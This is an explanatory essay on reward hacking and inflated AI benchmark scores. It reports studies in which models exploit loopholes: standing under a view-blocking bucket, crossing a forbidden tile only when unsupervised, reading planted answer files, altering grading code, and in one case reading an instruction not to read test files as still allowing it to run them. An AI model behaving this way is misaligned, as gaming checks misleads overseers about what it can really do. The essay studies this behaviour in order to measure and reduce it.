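Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, argue that people choose a proxy because it tracks the target under some familiar pattern of behavior, which they call the base policy. In their definition, a reward counts as a proxy if it has a positive correlation with the true reward R across the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy π that someone has optimized for the proxy does worse than the base policy on the true reward:

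$$J(\pi, R) < J(\pi_{\text{base}}, R)$$

One test of reward hacking used a traffic simulator in which a program controls a few self-driving cars among human drivers. The target was a short total commute, and the proxy was average speed. When people drive normally, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. But the program that optimized speed made its cars block the on-ramps, which kept highway traffic flowing freely while the cars stuck behind them never got on. The true reward fell from about −2,300 to −57,400.

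The correlation requirement excludes cases that nobody would call hacking. If a designer rewarded the exact opposite of the target, optimization would do harm, but the reward would not have been a reasonable proxy to begin with.

Laidlaw and colleagues' definition is more practical, because almost every real reward is hackable in the stricter sense. Its weakness is that the result depends on the base policy. If that starting behavior is poor enough, even a program that constantly exploits a loophole will count as an improvement.

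Neither definition covers a trick that leaves the true reward unchanged. When the packing-house crew colored 400 tomatoes, the number of ripe tomatoes that passed stayed at 450. If the manager wants only to ship as many ripe tomatoes as possible, the true reward didn't fall, so the trick doesn't qualify. But if each unripe tomato shipped cancels out a ripe one, the true reward fell from 400 to 80, so the trick qualifies. An agent that copies an answer it could never have worked out also falls outside both definitions, because it does no worse than it would have by failing. Benchmarks that measure reward hacking count such runs anyway, so the rates they report follow the broader, informal definition.

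### Failures of other kinds

A machine can disappoint its owners without hacking anything. Four invented tomato cases show the differences:

- In an honest failure, a sorting machine rejects ripe tomatoes because a lamp has burned out. The score falls along with the result that the manager wants.
- In overfitting, engineers tune a machine on 200 tomatoes and it picks up the particular blemishes on those 200. It sorts 98% of them correctly, but only 80% of new tomatoes from the same field.
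- In learning the wrong goal, a picking robot trains on the accurate verdicts of an expert taster, in a greenhouse where every ripe tomato is red. It learns to look for red. In another greenhouse, with a variety that stays green when ripe, it leaves the best fruit on the vine.
- In reward hacking, the robot dyes unripe tomatoes and the color sensor passes them.

The score is the best way to tell reward hacking from overfitting and from learning the wrong goal, because only the dyeing robot keeps its high score while missing the target. An overfitted robot would score poorly on new tomatoes, but the dye works on those too. The robot with the wrong goal had a correct reward throughout its training, and the taster would give it a lower score in the second greenhouse.

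Overfitting and reward hacking can overlap. A program that recognizes the visible tests and returns stored answers fails on new tests, like an overfitted model, but researchers usually count it as reward hacking because a person or model wrote it to fit those tests. A model can also score low on the target because it didn't understand the task, and that possibility complicates the best-known tomato experiment.

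### Watering tomatoes

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a paper from DeepMind, presents a set of small test worlds for AI agents. In one of them, an agent waters tomato plants by walking over them on a grid. Each plant has a 3% chance of drying out at each step. The observed reward is the number of tomatoes that look watered to the agent. The hidden reward, which the agent never receives, is the number that really are watered.

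One cell of the grid contains a bucket. An agent that enters this cell has the bucket over its head and can't see any dry plants, so every tomato looks watered. The agent earns the highest possible observed reward by standing there while the tomatoes dry out.

Leike and colleagues trained two standard learning programs in this world for a million steps each, and both learned to use the bucket. Laidlaw and colleagues later used a version with a sprinkler instead of the bucket. Their base policy earned a true reward of 5.86, compared with 2.35 for a program that optimized the proxy and 8.54 for one trained on the true reward, so the tomato world meets their definition as well.

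The test may seem unfair because the special cell, which merely blocks the agent's view, could have been a device that waters everything at once. Leike and colleagues accept that an agent can't be expected to tell the difference from the reward alone. They designed the test this way deliberately because real rewards also contain mistakes, and they want agents that follow the spirit of a reward.

Language models might do better, since they already know a good deal about what people want from tomato plants. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (June 2026), Çağatan and Zhao gave four language models the same worlds as grids of text characters. The prompt specified which symbol represented the model and which four moves it could make, but not the goal or the reward. Each episode lasted at most 50 moves.

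| Model | Observed reward | Hidden reward |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 13.26 | 3.41 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.72 | 3.64 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.78 | 3.78 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.01 | 5.01 |
| Approximate maximum | 55 | 15 |

The two columns rank the models in opposite orders, so a developer who picked the model with the highest observed reward would get the one that watered the fewest tomatoes.

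The table is weaker evidence that the models were trying to raise their reward, because nobody had told them there was one. GPT-5-mini's observed reward was less than a quarter of the maximum, so it can't have spent most of its time under the bucket, and it may have entered while exploring. Qwen3-235B-Instruct's equal scores suggest that it stayed away from the bucket, but it watered only about a third of the tomatoes it could have and may never have noticed the opportunity.

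Such scores can mislead. In another of the worlds, the hidden measure rewards an agent for not disabling its own off switch. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 41.27, close to the best possible, but its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the shutdown tile for an item to collect and walked into it.

### What happened when a model knew the goal

The prompts left out the goal, so the gap between the two rewards might reflect missing instructions rather than reward hacking. Çağatan and Zhao tested this in a grid version of the boat race. The boat earns 3 points each time it enters an arrow tile clockwise, and the hidden reward measures its progress around the track. A boat that moves back and forth over a single arrow can earn as many points as one that completes laps.

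Qwen3-235B-Instruct had a hidden score of −9.06 without a stated goal and 21.96 when told to complete laps. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 48.42 without being told the goal. Çağatan and Zhao conclude that the prompts were not the main problem, because a capable model can work out the task from the grid.

The numbers only partly support them. Telling Qwen3-235B-Instruct the goal closed 54% of the distance to the other model, so the missing instructions mattered a lot. But without the goal, its observed reward was also very low, at −19.94. It did badly by both measures and did not successfully exploit a loophole, which is closer to an ordinary failure. GPT-5-mini did get stuck moving back and forth over one arrow, but the check didn't include that model. The check also didn't cover the tomatoes, so it is unclear whether GPT-5-mini would have left the bucket alone if the prompt had asked it to water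 the plants.

### What reinforcement learning did to the gap

Çağatan and Zhao also trained four smaller Qwen models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, to raise the observed reward. They used two worlds with a separate hidden reward, the boat race and one called Absent Supervisor, but not the tomato world.

In Absent Supervisor, the shortest route to the goal crosses a forbidden tile. A supervisor is present in half of the episodes, and the model can tell when. Crossing the tile always lowers the hidden reward by 30 points, but it lowers the observed reward by 30 only when the supervisor is present. The table gives approximate scores for the two largest models. The 7-billion-parameter model's score in Absent Supervisor comes from the two of three training runs that succeeded.

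| | Observed before | Hidden before | Observed after | Hidden after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent Supervisor, 7 billion | −50 | −56 | 25 | 10 |
| Absent Supervisor, 14 billion | −63 | −63 | 40 | 25 |
| Boat race, 7 billion | −24 | −23 | 22 | 0 |
| Boat race, 14 billion | −35 | −29 | 22 | 0 |

Training produced a gap of 15 to 22 points where there had been little or none. In Absent Supervisor, 15 points is the average gap for a model that takes the shortcut every time the supervisor is absent. The smaller model's scores are consistent with always taking the shortcut, and the larger model's with taking it only when the supervisor is absent. The larger model earned more on both measures, but it seems to have learned the behavior the test was designed to detect.

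The hidden reward also rose in every row, so none of these results is reward hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, with the untrained model as the base policy. The models got better at the task but also learned a loophole, and they ended up well short of what an honest solution would have earned.

Çağatan and Zhao blame a lack of exploration, arguing that the models settle on the first strategy that earns reward and never find the intended one. They tried prompts that encouraged exploration, a longer memory of past moves, rewards for individual steps and a bonus for randomness, but none of these removed the loophole. A simpler explanation for these two worlds is that the observed reward gives a model little or no reason to prefer the intended behavior, so a model that explored enough to find it would probably still drop it. Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned an observed reward of about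 24 for completing laps as intended, hardly more than the 22 it earned for going back and forth. When the supervisor is absent, the safe route only adds steps.

### Rates in realistic tasks

Grid worlds make it easy to see how a model exploits a loophole, but they don't show how often models hack during ordinary computer work. Several benchmarks now measure that rate directly.

Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested 13 models on tasks such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up programs. Every task had an honest solution. The loopholes were of a kind that common test setups leave open, and nothing in the prompt mentioned cheating or monitoring. A grader that the agent couldn't reach recomputed the answers, while a separate program searched the record of each run for exploits. These fell into six broad kinds:

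- using information that someone left near the task
- changing the code that measures the result
- skipping or faking earlier steps
- satisfying a check on format without doing the work
- tailoring an answer to the visible tests
- disrupting the grading

Exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. With this sample size, a model that scored 0% could still have a true rate of up to about 1.3%. Thaman checked the automatic labels by hand for 50 flagged and 50 unflagged runs and found 3 false alarms and no missed exploits.

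All 13 rates went up on harder versions of the tasks, which had the same loopholes but needed about twice as many steps to solve honestly. The two Claude models' rates rose to 1.8% and 1.2%, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero's rose to 22.3%. Rates also jumped when Thaman chained five or more steps. The fifth step is the first that the grader checks against data the agent can't see, so the agent can no longer confirm that honest work will pass.

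For *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted loopholes in games so that a program could detect with certainty when an agent used one. Their Hack-Verifiable TextArena consists of 21 text games, including Wordle and Battleship, each with a small file system. Depending on the game, an agent might find a file with the answer, a bug in the rules or its opponent's private instructions. Each model played sets of three games, and a set counted as a hack if the model used a loophole in any of them. Averaged over the kinds of loophole, hacking rates for 12 models ranged from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast.

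A model's rate of reward hacking could differ widely from its average, depending on the exploit. GLM-5.1 read its opponent's instructions in 60% of the sets where it could, but opened a hidden answer file in only 10%. In a separate experiment with ten consecutive games of Wordle, a model that had used the answer file once almost always used it again.

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, August 2026) tested the most recent models on 89 programming and system administration tasks. The researchers added a folder with the reference solution and the grader's tests to each task, and a monitor recorded any access to those files. They ran the tasks with no extra instruction and then with four different warnings. The table shows the vaguest and the most specific warnings.

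| Model | No warning | Told to avoid unintended solutions | Told not to read the folder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 16.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 4.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 0% |

Each figure comes from fewer than 90 runs, so Gemini's rise after the vague warning could well be chance, but its rate clearly didn't fall by roughly half, as the others' did. All the figures are minimums because the monitor can't detect an agent that finds some other loophole.

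*ImpossibleBench* (2025) gives models coding tasks whose tests contradict the written instructions. A program can pass only by violating the instructions, so any pass shows that the model cheated. The tested models cheated frequently. A benchmark with flawed tasks can accidentally create the same conflict.

### Why nobody should average these rates

| Benchmark | What counts as a hack | What one count covers | Range of rates |
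|---|---|---|---|
| Thaman | Any of six kinds of exploit | One step, or one chain of steps | 0–13.9% |
| Hack-Verifiable TextArena | Using a planted loophole | Three games in a row | 8.5–28.5% |
| Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench, no warning | Opening planted solutions or tests | One task | 22.7–47.7% |
| *ImpossibleBench*, four models in 2026 | Passing contradictory tests | One impossible task | 78–100% |

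The unit of measurement alone can make hacking rates differ widely. If a model had a 10% chance of hacking in each game, independently of the others, it would hack at least once in 27% of three-game sets. The benchmarks also differ in how easy the loopholes are to find and in whether opening a file counts as hacking.

Roth, Bercovich and Efroni provide the clearest evidence that these details matter, because they ran the same four models on three benchmarks. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 cheated on 78% to 100% of the ImpossibleBench tasks, but on no more than 2% of those in EvilGenie, another set of coding problems. The order of the models also changed, with GLM-5.2 hacking the most of the four on Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench and the least on ImpossibleBench.

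No single number therefore describes how often a model hacks. The 0% for Claude Opus 4.5 and the 30.7% for Claude Opus 5 come from different benchmarks, so they don't show that the newer model is worse. In *EvalSafetyGap*, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) reviewed 373 studies of language model evaluation and safety, and similarly chose not to calculate a pooled figure because the studies used different tasks, graders and numbers of attempts. Rates are most useful for comparing models, prompts or task difficulty within one benchmark.

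### Do abler models hack more?

*ImpossibleBench* reports that stronger models generally cheat more, but the pattern is less clear in the other benchmarks. Across Thaman's 13 models, the correlation between the share of tasks solved and the exploit rate is only about 0.26. Claude Opus 4.5 solved the most tasks, 88.5%, with no recorded exploits, while OpenAI's o3 solved 87.9% and had an exploit rate of 11.8%. In Hack-Verifiable TextArena, the correlation between hack rate and the share of games won without hacking is 0.33, and it drops to 0.08 without the weakest player, Gemma 4.

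These results are compatible if ability has two opposing effects. A more capable model is better at finding loopholes, but it also needs them less often because it can solve more tasks honestly. On an impossible task, only skill at finding loopholes affects the score, so stronger models should cheat more. On ordinary tasks, the two effects can cancel out. This would also explain why hacking becomes more common as tasks get harder for a given model, which happened in all three benchmarks with solvable tasks.

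Training seems to matter more than general ability. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share the same base model, but V3 learned mostly from example answers and R1-Zero from reinforcement learning. Their exploit rates on Thaman's tasks were 0.6% and 13.9%, with a similar difference in each of the four task families. Among OpenAI's models, the rate rose from 0.9% for GPT-4o to 11.8% for o3, which relies much more on reinforcement learning.

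This association is between whole training processes, as Thaman points out, so something other than reinforcement learning could be responsible. The Claude 4.5 models were also trained with reinforcement learning, as one part of a broader process, and their hacking rates were close to zero. So reinforcement learning doesn't make frequent hacking inevitable.

### Whose intent matters

The US standards institute NIST argued in late 2025 that when an agent gets its answers from an answer file, its score doesn't show how well it can do the work being tested. This holds whether the agent was cheating or treated everything in its workspace as permitted. NIST therefore looks at whether a solution violates the evaluator's intent, even if no written rule forbade it. It adds that loopholes make comparisons unfair, because a model that sticks to the intended method can score lower than one that doesn't.

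The formal definitions also don't depend on the agent's intent, since they refer only to behavior and rewards. If an agent mistakes the bucket for a sprinkler, the tomatoes still don't get watered.

NIST treats a model's willingness to violate the spirit of its instructions as a separate but important issue. If a model misunderstood its instructions, clearer ones may be enough, but a model that understands a rule and looks for a way around it will probably need different training or closer supervision.

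Roth, Samanta and colleagues think that many of the hacks in their games were deliberate, because some models acknowledged the rules in their written reasoning before breaking them, and models that hacked once kept doing it. The repetition is weak evidence, since the prompts for these games didn't forbid reading other files, and a model that believed the file was allowed would also keep using it. Thaman found an explicit justification in 72% of exploits by models that show their reasoning, usually that the shortcut was more efficient, but written reasoning doesn't always reflect what produced the behavior.

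Changing the instructions gives better evidence. On Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench, three of the five models never opened the folder once the prompt forbade it, so those models follow a clear rule. Gemini 3.1 Pro still opened it in 16.3% of runs, which is hard to explain by ambiguity. In one run, GLM-5.2 reasoned that an instruction not to read the files still allowed it to run them.

Claude Opus 5 behaved differently in a run that included no warning. It used the reference solution, said so in its final report and offered to redo the task without it. A person reading that report can decide whether the work is acceptable, but an automatic grader would record a pass, and the score would overstate what the model had done by itself.

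NIST's approach works only if the evaluator has a definite intent. A manager who never decided whether gassed tomatoes count as ripe can't accuse a packer of cheating by gassing them. Evaluators face the same problem when an agent looks up a published solution or reuses existing code, since both are normal practice in many jobs. They can avoid most disputes by writing down which methods are allowed before they run the test.

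## Benchmark scores that overstate ability

An agent can follow every written rule and still get a score that overstates its ability. Programming benchmarks are a clear example because a program grades the code, whereas in practice a person decides whether the code is good enough to use.

### Code that passes the tests but that maintainers would reject

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming tasks from 12 open-source projects. Each is based on a real problem that somebody reported and a programmer fixed. The model gets the report and the project's code from before the fix, and writes a change to the code. A grader then runs tests the model never sees, some to check the fix and others to check that the rest of the program still works. A score of 60% means that the model's changes passed the tests on 300 tasks, which can overstate the share of such problems it could resolve for a real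 project.

In March 2026 METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, checked that reading with four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects, scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. Maintainers decide which changes a project accepts. The four reviewed 296 changes that five AI models had written for 95 of the tasks, and decided whether they would accept each one. All but 31 had passed the automatic tests. METR didn't tell the reviewers whether a person or a model had written a change, though they may sometimes have guessed.

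The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had already accepted. This time they accepted only 68% of them, so a rejection doesn't always mean that the code is bad. To allow for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. A model with 34% of its changes accepted gets an adjusted rate of 50%.

On average, the models' test scores were 34.9 percentage points higher than their acceptance rates before the adjustment, and 24.2 points higher after it. The underlying averages follow from these two gaps. If T is the test score and A the unadjusted acceptance rate, then

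$$T - A = 34.9 \qquad\text{and}\qquad T - \frac{A}{0.68} = 24.2$$

The test score is about 58%, while the acceptance rate is about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. The maintainers would have accepted about four in ten of the AI-written changes that passed the tests, compared with nearly seven in ten of the human-written ones.

The adjustment relies on only 47 human changes, and METR's error margins don't include the uncertainty from such a small sample. The true baseline could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, which would put the adjusted gap between about 16 and 30 points. The gap is real, but 24.2 points is only a rough estimate of its size.

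Some rejections were for poor code quality, such as wordy code or a style that broke the project's conventions, which the tests were never meant to measure. Others were for more serious failures that the tests should have caught, where the change damaged another part of the program or didn't fix the reported problem. The mix varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more cases where its change passed and still didn't work properly. Most of the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than Anthropic's models.

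METR does not conclude that the models are fundamentally unable to write acceptable code. Each model had one attempt at each task, while a human developer usually revises a change after a review. METR thinks better prompting could solve many of the problems. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later ones may do better. The reviewers worked on old issues without their usual automatic checks, but METR told them to overlook missing tests, which favored the models.

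Goodhart's law predicts that a gap like this will widen as developers work to raise the score. The gap alone isn't evidence of the law, because the tests could have been equally lenient from the start. METR found that test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than adjusted acceptance rates, with a standard error of 5.5 points. When it counted only models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. The study is therefore only weak evidence that the gap is growing, though it strongly supports the gap's existence.

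### Flawed tests can raise or lower a score

Automatic tests can also reject good work. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks.

The most common flaw, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that required a detail the description didn't specify. One task was to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. Its tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the description didn't mention, so a correct solution that used another name failed. In another 18.8% of the tasks, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description.

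The 59.4% figure applies only to the tasks OpenAI selected because a strong model often failed them. It amounts to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the 500 in the benchmark. If no honest solution could pass those 82, a perfect programmer would score about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, which would leave little room for real progress to show.

These flaws also matter for the maintainer study, which assumed that maintainers would reject any change that failed the tests. METR had maintainers review 31 such changes, covering 27 tasks, and found only one task where the tests had rejected acceptable work. But METR didn't choose those changes at random. If the tests reject acceptable work more often than this sample suggests, the true gap is somewhat smaller than METR's estimate.

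OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer and more realistic tasks. On its 731 public tasks, the pass rate of leading models rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too, in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks, which two groups then examined:

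- AI agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final decision. This review judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark.
- Experienced software engineers, five for each task, judged 249 broken, or 34.1%.

OpenAI put the overall figure at about 30% and withdrew its recommendation.

Broken tasks can lower or raise a benchmark score. Overly strict tests lower it by failing correct solutions, and descriptions that omit or misstate a requirement also lower it. Low-coverage tests check too little of the requested feature, so they can raise the score by letting incomplete fixes pass. For 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, low coverage was the label engineers chose most often, while the figure from the agent review was 4.1%.

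An invented benchmark of 100 tasks shows the combined effect. On 20 tasks, strict tests fail half of the correct solutions. On another 10, low-coverage tests pass half of the wrong ones. The remaining 70 tasks are sound. If a model can really solve a share p of each kind of task, its expected score is

$$0.7p + 0.1p + 0.1\left(p+\frac{1-p}{2}\right) = 0.85p + 0.05$$

| Share of tasks the model can really solve | Expected score |
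|---|---|
| 20% | 22% |
| 60% | 56% |
| 90% | 81.5% |

The flaws raise the weak model's score and lower the other two, but all three models stay in the right order. This assumes that the flaws apply equally to every model.

The real figures for SWE-Bench Pro suggest that it may not. If 27.4% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task and no broken one would score 72.6%. A model that scores 80.3% must have passed broken tasks that make up at least 7.7% of the benchmark, but the agent review labeled only 4.1% of tasks as low coverage. By the engineers' counts, the model must have passed broken tasks that make up at least 14.4% of the benchmark, but only 9.4% of tasks had low coverage. Some tasks have more than one flaw, so these counts aren't conclusive. But the model probably passed some tasks by guessing a requirement that the description left out, or by already knowing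 it.

Weak grading affects more than these two benchmarks. Buntz (2026) reports in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, audited eight prominent agent benchmarks and got perfect or nearly perfect scores on most of them without solving any tasks.

### Test answers in the training data

Contamination means that test items or their solutions appear in a model's training data. This can happen unintentionally. The tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from public projects, and developers train models on public code, including the fixes that serve as reference solutions. A contaminated model can pass a task by remembering a fix it couldn't have worked out.

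OpenAI noticed the problem when its GPT-5.2 model solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. The tests for one task, from the web framework Django, required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description didn't explicitly request. The model wrote in its reasoning that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1.

Those 31 tasks account for 6.2 points on a 500-task benchmark. The best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen by 6 points in the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%, so the effect of contamination could be as large as half a year of apparent progress. The 6.2 points are only a rough estimate of that effect, because GPT-5.2 may have solved some of the 31 tasks by guessing well, and memory may also have helped it with tasks that nobody had considered impossible.

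To find out whether other developers' models had the same problem, OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models about each task over 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's identifier, produced the corrected line of code and its line numbers. OpenAI also checked whether GPT-5's questions had leaked too much of the answer.

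A model that recites a fix has almost certainly seen it, but that doesn't prove the exposure raised its score. OpenAI reports some evidence that it did, since models were more likely to solve tasks they had seen. Using the same method, OpenAI found fewer and milder cases on SWE-Bench Pro, where no model could recite a complete fix.

A model that can't recite a benchmark's answers may still have been trained on them. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) cite a review of 55 studies, which concluded that no detection method works reliably for every type of contamination and stage of training. They use this finding and the flaws in the tests to reject benchmark scores as evidence that language models have acquired general abilities.

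If a model saw the test questions during training, its scores are weaker evidence of ability, but it may still have the ability. A student who saw the exam in advance may also know the subject. Other evidence can separate memorization from ability. For instance, if a model solves a problem that nobody had solved before, it can't have memorized the answer.

### Publishing the best of 27 variants

Chatbot Arena is harder to contaminate because its users supply new questions every day. The site shows each user two anonymous answers and asks which is better, and a statistical model converts the votes into a score for each chatbot. On the usual scale, a chatbot with a 20-point lead wins about 53% of direct comparisons.

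In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined two million comparisons between models on Chatbot Arena. They found that Meta had tested 27 private variants on the site shortly before it released its Llama 4 models, and that Google had tested 10 in the first three months of 2025. Developers could choose which variant to release and keep the other scores private. The researchers couldn't see those private scores, so they couldn't measure how much Meta or Google gained. Several of them work at Cohere, whose own models compete on the site.

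Publishing the best of several noisy scores is the regressional failure described earlier, with variants in place of tomatoes. Suppose that all 27 have a true score of 1,200, and that the limited number of votes gives each measured score a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The largest of 27 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.0, so the best measured score averages

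$$1200 + 2.0 \times 10 = 1220$$

The developer gains about 20 points without improving anything. A competitor with a single model that is truly 10 points better will average 1,210 and usually rank lower.

An error of 10 points is realistic. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model, which scored 1,069 and 1,052, each with a margin of error of about 20 points either way. Four other models ranked between the two copies. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, and nine models ranked between them.

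LMArena disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, saying that the scores of the identical copies differ by no more than the expected noise. That is true, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer who publishes the best of several scores benefits from this noise.

LMArena's objection to the paper's simulation is stronger. Singh and colleagues mention a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. LMArena points out that the simulated gain depends on the spread of the variants' scores, and that the researchers chose this spread arbitrarily. In LMArena's own analysis, the gain is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and it shrinks toward zero as new votes come in.

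If the old votes stay in the total, an excess of 11 points after 3,000 votes falls, after F new ones, to

$$11 \times \frac{3000}{3000+F}$$

By this calculation, the excess would fall to 6.6 points after 2,000 new votes and 2.5 points after 10,000. LMArena announced that if a developer had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 new votes. Well over half of the excess would remain when LMArena removed that label.

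LMArena also denies favoring large companies. It says any developer may test as many variants as the site has room for, under a policy it published in March 2024, and that helping developers find their best model is a good thing. That is a fair point when the variants really differ, but readers who see only the winning score can't tell how much of its lead comes from luck.

Developers can also train on the kind of prompts that Arena users write. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the site's data. In an experiment, the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%. Its win rate on ArenaHard, a related benchmark, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. LMArena replies that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 items judged by a language model, so the result doesn't show what would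 happen on the live site. The experiment still shows that training for one style of test can raise a score far more than it improves performance on other tasks.

### One model, two scores

A single score can also leave out the conditions of the test. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules and goals a model has to work out by playing. The score depends on how many actions the model needs compared with people. ARC Prize, which runs the test, said that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in November 2026 with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*). ARC Prize's results table lists only the 100%.

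The setup, or harness, is the software that connects a model to the test and controls what the model can remember. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two versions for an earlier model, released in September. With the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted harness also preserves the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. The scores below are for different reasoning-effort settings, which affect how much the model reasons before it acts.

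| GPT-6 Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Raising the effort setting from low to maximum more than tripled the score on the standard harness but made almost no difference with the adapted harness.

Comparisons across setups can therefore exaggerate progress. ARC Prize's table lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% and GPT-6 at 99.95%, but the first score comes from the standard harness and the second from the adapted one. On the standard harness, GPT-6 scored 62.7%. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* makes the difference between the setups clear, but its title overstates the harness's role, because 62.7% was itself a record for the standard harness.

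A standard setup can also make a model look worse than it is. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to figure out the game again on each move. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized the history instead, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

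According to The Decoder, ARC Prize responded that a common setup without provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair. A customer who will use the model with its memory features learns more from the adapted score, while a researcher comparing models under equal conditions needs the standard one. ARC Prize has since said it will report both scores and label them.

### What a ranking can still show

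The maintainer study can be used to check whether a benchmark ranks models correctly even when its scores are too high. METR calculated each model's time horizon twice, once from the automatic tests and once from the maintainers' decisions. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

| Model | By automatic tests | By maintainers' decisions |
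|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

The tests overstate the time horizon by a factor of 2 for the oldest model and about 20 for GPT-5. They rank the models more reliably. Of the ten pairs, six keep their order, three reverse and one becomes a tie. All three reversals are among the models that the tests put close together, at 31, 35 and 39 minutes. These estimates are rough because most of the tasks take people similar amounts of time and METR had to extrapolate.

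The tie is more worrying, since GPT-5 was far ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the tests but only level with it in the maintainers' judgment, probably in part because GPT-5's code quality was weaker. A ranking is most reliable when the benchmark's flaws affect every model about equally, as in the invented benchmark with 100 tasks. It is less reliable when one model has seen more of the answers, when its developer has tested more variants, or when it is weak at something the tests don't measure.

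METR accepts benchmarks as a way to compare models but warns against treating them as decisive evidence of real-world usefulness. The tests correctly ranked Claude Sonnet 4.5 above the other four models. But if a project had used the models' average test score to predict how many of their changes its maintainers would accept, its prediction would have been about two and a half times the actual number.

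## How to detect the gap and what reduces it

The manager can't tell from the packing house's score whether the crew is ripening tomatoes or coloring them, because both get 82%. The manager needs an audit measure, a check that tests for the target more directly, takes more work, and isn't used in the optimization. Here that means cutting fruit open and tasting it.

### Where the two curves part

Suppose the manager cuts open 100 random tomatoes that passed and finds 62 ripe. By the Wilson formula, a standard way to calculate the margin of error for a share, the true share of ripe fruit is probably between 52% and 71%. It was 90% before the crew found its treatment, so bad luck in sampling can't plausibly explain the drop. But a sample of 100 is too small to distinguish 55% from 65%, and it would often fail to reveal a fall from 90% to 85%. Cutting open four times as many tomatoes would only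 halve the margin of error.

The manager has to choose which fruit to audit, since the crew could hand over the ripest. A single audit isn't enough, because without the earlier figure, 62% might only mean that the sensor had always been lenient. Regular audits show whether the ripe share is falling while the score rises, and roughly when that began.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared a cheap judge with a stronger one, which cost about 20 times as much, while training a language model on medical questions. The cheap judge, also a model, produced the reward by grading each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer to that question. Every 20 training steps, both judges graded answers to a separate set of questions. Both scores rose until about step 240, when the stronger judge's score peaked at 31%. The stronger judge's score then fell while the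 cheap judge's climbed to 72%, and the gap between them widened from 29 to 44 points.

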